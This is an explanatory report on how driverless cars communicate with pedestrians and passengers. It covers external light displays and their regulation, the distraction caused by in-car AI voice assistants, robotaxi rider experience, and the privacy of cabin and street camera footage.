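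Field studies suggest that this makes a large difference. De Winter and Dodou describe a test of a light strip in busy city traffic. Participants said afterwards that they hadn't noticed it, though most liked the idea of such a display. In a Wizard-of-Oz study on real roads, people did not look at the car more often when it had a display. A display can help people who look at it and still go unnoticed by most of those who pass, so these findings don't contradict the laboratory results.

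Repeated encounters may help people learn these signals. At one airport, researchers fitted 102 vehicles with front brake lights for three and a half months. They asked 197 staff how often they had positive and negative experiences with the lights, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("very often"). The average was 3.35 for positive experiences and 1.99 for negative ones. Airport staff see the same vehicles every day, so they had a much better chance to learn the signal than someone who occasionally sees a robotaxi. In another study, 17 of 30 people called the signals on an automated shuttle necessary, but 14 said the signals made no difference to how well they could understand or predict the shuttle.

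Laboratory experiments can time people's decisions, while tests on real roads often rely on what people say afterwards. Tran and colleagues did not combine the results of the studies they reviewed into one estimate because the settings and measurements differed too much. Only ten publications in their review looked at driverless cars in use or being tested on public roads.

### The dispute over whether cars need displays

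Opponents of displays argue that drivers give few signals that need replacing. Pedestrians mostly judge a car by its movement, and in a Stanford study they crossed normally in front of a car whose driver was disguised as a seat. Each extra light also divides pedestrians' attention, especially where several cars are signalling at once.

Supporters of displays answer that people often misread a vehicle's movement. De Winter and Dodou cite a study of 56 crashes at European junctions in which vehicles hit pedestrians or cyclists. In 36 of them, the person had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, and some had wrongly assumed that the driver had noticed them. However, a car that reliably detects people and slows down could prevent some of these crashes without signalling anything, which weakens the study as evidence for displays.

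In one car park, pedestrians looked at the driver in 65% of encounters, and when they did, drivers were more likely to decide clearly whether to stop or go instead of slowing hesitantly. A display on a driverless car may reassure pedestrians in such a place, but it can't restore the influence that eye contact gave them over drivers.

People generally say they want displays. In the experiment by De Clercq and colleagues, 23 of 28 participants ranked the car without a display last. But people in an experiment about displays are likely to see why they might be useful, and even the pedestrians who overlooked the light strip in city traffic liked the idea. The public would probably accept displays, but this approval doesn't show that displays would make crossing safer.

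Another objection is that nobody has agreed on a design, and one survey had found 70 concepts by mid-2019. A pedestrian can't learn a different code for every manufacturer, and a light that means one car is stopping could mean only that another is driving itself. Supporters can reply that turn signals also began as optional additions to hand signals, before regulators settled their colour and position. That is a good argument for agreeing on a standard, but not for putting many incompatible displays on the road first.

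Tran and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask whether all cars need displays. They compare the dispute with one over pedestrian signals that make sounds for blind people. These were controversial in the mid-twentieth century, and even major organisations representing blind Americans disagreed about them. The debate later moved on to which junctions needed them, who would benefit and how they should work.

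On present evidence, displays seem most useful in low-speed standoffs, such as the German junction, where everyone is waiting and nobody's movement shows who will go first. They add less at an ordinary crossing if the car brakes early and firmly. People who can't easily judge a car's speed may need a signal even there, but a light won't help those who are blind.

### What cars carry and what the rules allow

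Waymo's cars have a roof dome with lights. In 2020 the dome showed identifiers that helped passengers find their car. By 2023, according to Tran and colleagues, it also showed symbols to warn others that someone was crossing or getting in or out, and messages to warn cyclists that a door was about to open. From these warnings, people can learn of a hazard they might not see and decide for themselves what to do. The cars also play a high-pitched melody to help passengers with poor sight find them.

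Mercedes-Benz has received approval for turquoise lights that show when a car is driving itself. A person still sits at the wheel, and if that person is looking at a phone, a police officer can see from the lights that this may be allowed. The lights don't show whether the car has noticed a pedestrian or will stop for her.

Many driverless cars have no special display. Tran and colleagues found no publicly documented, widely used displays on cars from the Chinese companies Baidu and Pony.ai, though they caution that English-language sources cover China poorly. WeRide, another Chinese company, uses an ordinary horn to match local driving habits. Zoox, an American robotaxi company, relies on coloured lights and familiar turn signals.

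American and Canadian standards restrict the colour, position, brightness and flashing of vehicles' exterior lamps so that new signals aren't mistaken for brake lights or turn signals. A United Nations regulation allows vehicles to project only white symbols onto the road, but doesn't specify their shape. A white walking figure could meet the colour rule and still mislead people, as the cyan one did in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

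Rules for driverless cars mostly deal with showing that a car is driving itself. Singapore can require distinctive lighting for this purpose during trials, and China issued a draft standard for such lamps in 2023. International guidance from 2018 advises against giving pedestrians instructions, but de Winter and Dodou found almost nothing in it about what a display should look like.

Tran and colleagues describe the development of these signals as a funnel. Researchers and carmakers proposed projections, faces, screens and speech. Companies put a few simpler designs on the road, and regulators have permitted even fewer. The review presents this narrowing as a way to keep signals safe and usable, and recommends a small common set that allows additions for particular places or groups.

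The signals that fit existing lighting rules may not be the ones people understand best. Researchers have mostly tested signals that show a car is giving way, while regulators have concentrated on lamps that show it is driving itself. A pedestrian who knows what a turquoise light means can tell that the driver may not be watching the road, but she still has to judge from the car's speed whether to cross.

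## Conversation and privacy in cars with AI

People in a car may also be talking to an AI assistant. Drivers who do this still need most of their attention for the road. Robotaxi passengers can give the conversation their full attention, but they have no driver to talk to, and cameras may be recording them.

### Why passengers pause and callers don't

A passenger can stop talking when a hazard appears on the road, but a caller can't see the hazard and keeps talking. Charlton (2009), in *Driving while conversing*, compared the two in a driving simulator. Passengers slowed their talk as the driver approached a hazard, which Charlton calls conversation suppression, and sometimes pointed the hazard out. Callers on a hands-free phone did neither, and drivers talking to them were worse at reacting to hazards and avoiding them than drivers talking to passengers.

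In another simulator experiment, 41 drivers talked with friends, by phone or in the car, about times when their lives had been in danger. Drivers and friends alike knew that the driver had to leave the motorway at a rest area about eight miles away. Half of the drivers on the phone, whose friends couldn't see the exit approaching, missed it, while almost all those with a passenger took it, according to the University of Utah's *Drivers Distracted More by Cell Phones Than by Passengers* (2008).

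Letting the caller see the road does not always solve the problem. Some of Charlton's remote partners, who could watch the driver's situation through a window into the simulator, held back a little and gave a few warnings, but not enough to prevent the harm to driving. Giving callers video of both the road and the driver's face worked much better in the experiment in *Providing Views of the Driving Scene to Drivers’ Conversation Partners*. Pacific Standard's *Distracted While Driving?* reported that drivers had about 3.4 collisions for every hundred times another car cut in when callers had video, compared with 6.5 on voice calls. Seeing a tense face may have helped callers judge when to be quiet, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

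*Does Talking on a Cell Phone, With a Passenger, or Dialing Affect Driving Performance?* (2018) combined 106 experiments with 4,382 participants and found that talking with a passenger impaired driving about as much as talking on the phone. Some of the experiments used assigned mental tasks instead of natural conversation, so passengers probably had little chance to pause when driving became harder. Still, a passenger who keeps talking through a difficult junction is no less distracting than a caller.

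### Driving while talking to Gemini

An assistant that can't see the road is in the same position as someone phoning the driver. *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini Live, Google's voice assistant, on public roads in Maryland. Two of the five authors work at Google. The researchers recruited 32 drivers to reach their target of 24.

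A device on the driver's collarbone buzzed every three to five seconds, and the driver had to press a button on one finger. People miss more buzzes when their minds are busy. The most demanding task combined simple sums with lists of words to remember.

| Task | Buzzes missed | Average glance at the screen | Total time looking at the screen | Approximate length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following directions on the screen | 28.7% | 0.58 s | 16.5 s | 5 min |
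| Hands-free phone call | 43.1% | 0.60 s | 13.2 s | 1.5 min |
| One question to Gemini | 44.5% | 0.70 s | 5.6 s | 35 s |
| Longer conversation with Gemini | 43.0% | 0.63 s | 10.1 s | 2 min |
| Sums and word lists | 52.3% | 0.48 s | 13.3 s | 6 min |

Talking to Gemini took about as much of drivers' attention as a phone call, and it did not become more demanding as the conversation went on. Drivers took 0.99 seconds to respond to a buzz during longer conversations, compared with 0.89 seconds when they were only following directions. Their glances lasted well under the two-second limit in American guidelines on average.

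The single question had the lowest totals, but it was also the shortest task. Drivers spent about 16% of it looking at the screen (5.6 of 35 seconds), compared with about 8% of a longer conversation. Between glances they watched the road for an average of 3.9 seconds, less than the six seconds that Monk and colleagues consider enough to regain awareness of the traffic. Drivers had to tap the screen twice to start Gemini, which probably explains many of these glances, so opening it by voice would help.

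Gemini's resemblance to a phone call may or may not be reassuring, depending on which evidence one trusts. Monk and colleagues cite studies of everyday driving in which hands-free calls did not raise the risk of a crash. But drivers in ordinary traffic can save their calls for easy stretches of road, whereas in a simulator the researcher decides when a hazard appears. The test route also avoided motorways, and the researchers did not measure how drivers responded to real hazards. The results suggest that talking to Gemini is no worse than a phone call, but they don't show that it is as safe as talking to a considerate passenger.

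Conversation might help drivers stay awake and attentive when they have too little to do. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) describes Zoe, an AI companion meant to do this in cars that drive themselves but may need the driver to take over. Zoe's designers put safety prompts first and limited other activities to a few seconds so that Zoe would not distract the driver.

### Could an assistant pause like a passenger?

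More than a decade ago, researchers built an in-car assistant that could pause while the driver changed lanes. Kousidis, Kennington and colleagues (2014), in *A Multimodal In-Car Dialogue System That Tracks The Driver's Attention*, had people drive along a simulated five-lane road while a voice read out calendar entries. From time to time, a green light above the road signalled them to change lanes. One version of the system stopped talking when the light came into view and resumed once the car was back in the middle lane, while the other kept talking throughout.

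People drove better with the version that paused, and remembered more of what it had said. A companion paper, *Better Driving and Recall* (2014), reports that these drivers did as well on both tasks as people who had only one. In a later experiment, drivers could restart the voice by nodding or saying "okay", and this did not worsen their driving or recall.

Kousidis and colleagues' system could stop speaking at the end of a word, which matters when the car is moving fast. At 150 words a minute, a 15-word sentence takes 6 seconds, and a car travelling at 45 miles per hour covers about 120 metres in that time. Stopping after the current word takes about 0.4 seconds, in which the car covers about 8 metres.

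The simulator gave the system the exact time of each lane change in advance. A real car would have to predict which situations will be difficult, and an assistant running on a phone may have access to the car's speed and location but be unable to detect that a cyclist is about to pull out. Cars that track other road users have much of the necessary information. The carmaker would have to share it with the assistant in time, and the assistant would have to stay silent in uncertain cases.

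The assistant would also need to get the driver to stop talking, since research reviewed by Monk and colleagues shows that speaking interferes with driving more than listening does. If the assistant suddenly went silent, she might just ask whether it was still there. Charlton found that when a phone sounded warning tones during a call, the conversation became more like one with a passenger, and people drove nearly as well as those who weren't talking at all. *Silence, please! interrupting in-car phone conversations* describes an assistant that goes further by cutting the line during dangerous moments and telling both people.

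### What goes when the driver goes

With no driver in a robotaxi, passengers can't distract anyone, but they also have nobody to ask for a favour. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 riders in China and took 22 rides themselves. Many of the riders were glad to avoid small talk. One said some drivers talked too much and it felt impolite to discourage them. Others no longer had to ask a stranger to turn down the music or open a window, and liked knowing that no driver would take a detour or demand an extra fee for the return trip.

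Riders also lost the help they could get by asking a driver. A robotaxi couldn't lift a heavy suitcase into the boot or stop while someone bought a bottle of water. One man's robotaxi dropped him beside 200 metres of guardrail, so he had to walk along the road with cars passing close by. He had chosen the spot in the app, which did not show the guardrail, and he couldn't ask the car to go a little further. Riders had to accept the platform's route, too.

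For some people, the driver is a threat. In November 2026, Waymo ran advertising about women's safety. In *Waymo's Latest Play To Win Over Humans To Driverless Taxis*, Chemello (2026) expresses unease that the advertising uses women's fears to sell rides. The fears have a basis. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Uber had received a report of sexual assault or misconduct in the United States about every eight minutes, on average, from 2017 to 2022. Uber said that about three-quarters of the reports were about less serious behaviour, such as comments on someone's appearance, and that nearly all trips passed without incident. A car without a driver removes one possible source of harassment, but it could not help a woman in San Francisco when two men blocked her robotaxi.

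Researchers have hardly studied how passengers in robotaxis talk to one another. One of the riders Deng and He interviewed felt freer to speak her mind because the car seemed like hers and not a driver's. Another said he would say nothing private because he knew the car was recording. Friends riding together might therefore talk more openly if they think about the missing driver, or less openly if they think about the camera.

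### What the car tells its passengers

Like pedestrians, passengers may want to know whether the car has noticed a hazard. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) put 41 people in the passenger seat of a simulated driverless car. In some rides, a voice immediately announced every event, such as a pedestrian crossing the road or a slight delay. In others, the voice followed a script that had it speak immediately, wait 20 seconds or say nothing, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing.

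| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Announces everything | Speaks selectively |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interruption | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| Appropriateness | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| Usefulness | 4.51 | 3.71 |
| Trust in the decision to speak or not | 4.95 | 4.96 |

The selective voice was less intrusive but also less useful. Trust ratings were nearly identical overall, but passengers who already trusted driverless cars tended to trust the selective voice more, while those who were wary of the cars tended to trust it less. When the car stopped for a pedestrian and the voice said nothing, some passengers took the silence as good judgment. Others missed the confirmation, and one said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event."

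A sensible design would let nervous passengers ask for more announcements and turn them off later. The participants were all between 19 and 30 and were in no danger of a collision, so older passengers in real traffic might want more reassurance.

Waymo added Google's Gemini to its new Ojai robotaxis in July 2026. Riders can ask it to change the temperature, tell them about landmarks or help them practise a language, according to Carscoops' *You Can Now Chat To Waymo’s Newest Robotaxi*. It may not answer questions about the car's driving, which matter most to an anxious rider. In December 2025 the software researcher Jane Manchun Wong found Waymo's instructions for a version then unreleased, which barred Gemini from explaining or commenting on what the car was doing in traffic and from changing the route.

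The restriction on commenting is reasonable because a language model that doesn't receive the driving software's data would have to guess why the car braked, and a confident wrong answer could be worse than no answer. But if the released version follows the same rule, a rider who asks "Did you see that cyclist?" will have to judge from the car's movement whether it detected the cyclist, as pedestrians do.

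### Reaching a human

Waymo riders can call a support agent from the car's screen or from the app, and can tell the car to pull over. These controls help only if frightened riders can find them. During one of Deng and He's rides, the car began to drive abnormally slowly. The researcher wanted to stop and get out but saw no emergency button. She eventually noticed a phone icon on the screen and reached customer service. A remote safety driver then stopped the car, but nobody explained what had gone wrong.

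When Deng and He then searched for safety features, they found an SOS button in an inconspicuous place above the front passenger seat of one company's cars. In another case, the safety video told riders to press a button to open the door in an emergency, while a sign on the door told them to pull the handle twice. An assistant could help here, because a frightened rider can say "I want to get out" without searching for an icon. The assistant should then connect the rider to a person immediately instead of trying to solve the problem itself.

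### Who can see and hear the cabin

Most riders Deng and He interviewed accepted recording, and some welcomed it as a way to find lost property or discourage smoking. Several found a camera less intrusive than a driver. One reasoned that a driver might remember a personal conversation, whereas nobody would look for one passenger among so many recordings. Another thought the camera was only for calls and recorded nothing, which Deng and He identify as a misunderstanding.

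These riders were aged 19 to 29 and had all chosen to take a robotaxi, so the sample probably left out people who strongly object to cameras. Their sense of privacy was also a poor guide to how private they were, because a camera is easier to ignore than a driver but leaves a more lasting record. Some riders worried more about leaks than about the recording itself, and one wanted to know whether staff could watch any car live or only after an incident.

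Before Gemini's arrival, Waymo told riders that cameras record inside the car and that staff may review the video, for instance to check on safety, cleanliness or lost items. Microphones were on only during support calls. In April 2025 Wong found a draft privacy notice in which Waymo reserved the right to train generative AI on cabin video linked to a rider's identity, unless the rider opted out. Waymo said this was placeholder text that did not reflect its plans.

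A voice assistant also uses the car's microphone. Waymo says that Gemini stays inactive until a rider starts to interact with it, Carscoops reported. That protects someone who never uses it, but when two friends share a car, one can start Gemini while the other is talking about her divorce. In places where everyone has to consent to a recording, the friend's request to Gemini might not count as consent for both of them. A clear light and sound while the microphone is on would at least give her the chance to stop talking.

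Privacy policies also protect people only if employees follow them. Reuters reported in 2023 that groups of Tesla employees had shared private videos from customers' cars among themselves between 2019 and 2022, some of them embarrassing. The videos came from cameras that people had accepted as safety equipment. Riders therefore need to know what a company records and how it limits and logs its employees' access to the recordings.

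### Footage of the street

A driverless car needs exterior cameras to drive, so it also films people outside it. They can recognize a robotaxi more easily than camera glasses, but they can't ask it to stop filming, and few will cross the street to avoid it.

A fleet can film much of a city without anyone planning to watch it. Suppose a city has 2,000 kilometres of streets and 500 robotaxis that average 16 km/h while on the road:

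*500 × 16 / 2,000 = 4 passes an hour*

A robotaxi would then pass a typical spot about every 15 minutes. Real cars cluster on busy streets, so a bar or clinic in the centre might appear in the footage far more often than a house in a quiet suburb.

San Francisco's police department told officers in a training document, which Motherboard published in 2022, that driverless cars record their surroundings continuously and could provide leads. In 2023, Bloomberg found at least nine search warrants for robotaxi footage in San Francisco and in Maricopa County, Arizona. In April 2025, Los Angeles police published video from a Waymo that showed a driver hitting a pedestrian and leaving, and asked the public for help.

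The Los Angeles case is a good argument for using the footage, because the victim of a hit-and-run may have no other witness. Waymo says it requires a valid legal request, usually a warrant, subpoena or court order, and tries to narrow requests that are too broad. But the people in the footage may never learn of a request, because it goes to the company. Requests can also differ greatly in scope, from one car at one junction to every face near a protest. By the standard of contextual integrity, people expect a passing car to use what its cameras see to avoid hitting them, not to keep a record of where they were.

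How long a company keeps its footage therefore matters as much as how carefully it reviews warrants. It needs video of crashes and unusual situations for investigations and for improving its software. If it deleted the rest within days, police could still request footage of last night's hit-and-run, but nobody could use the footage to trace where a person had been for the past year.
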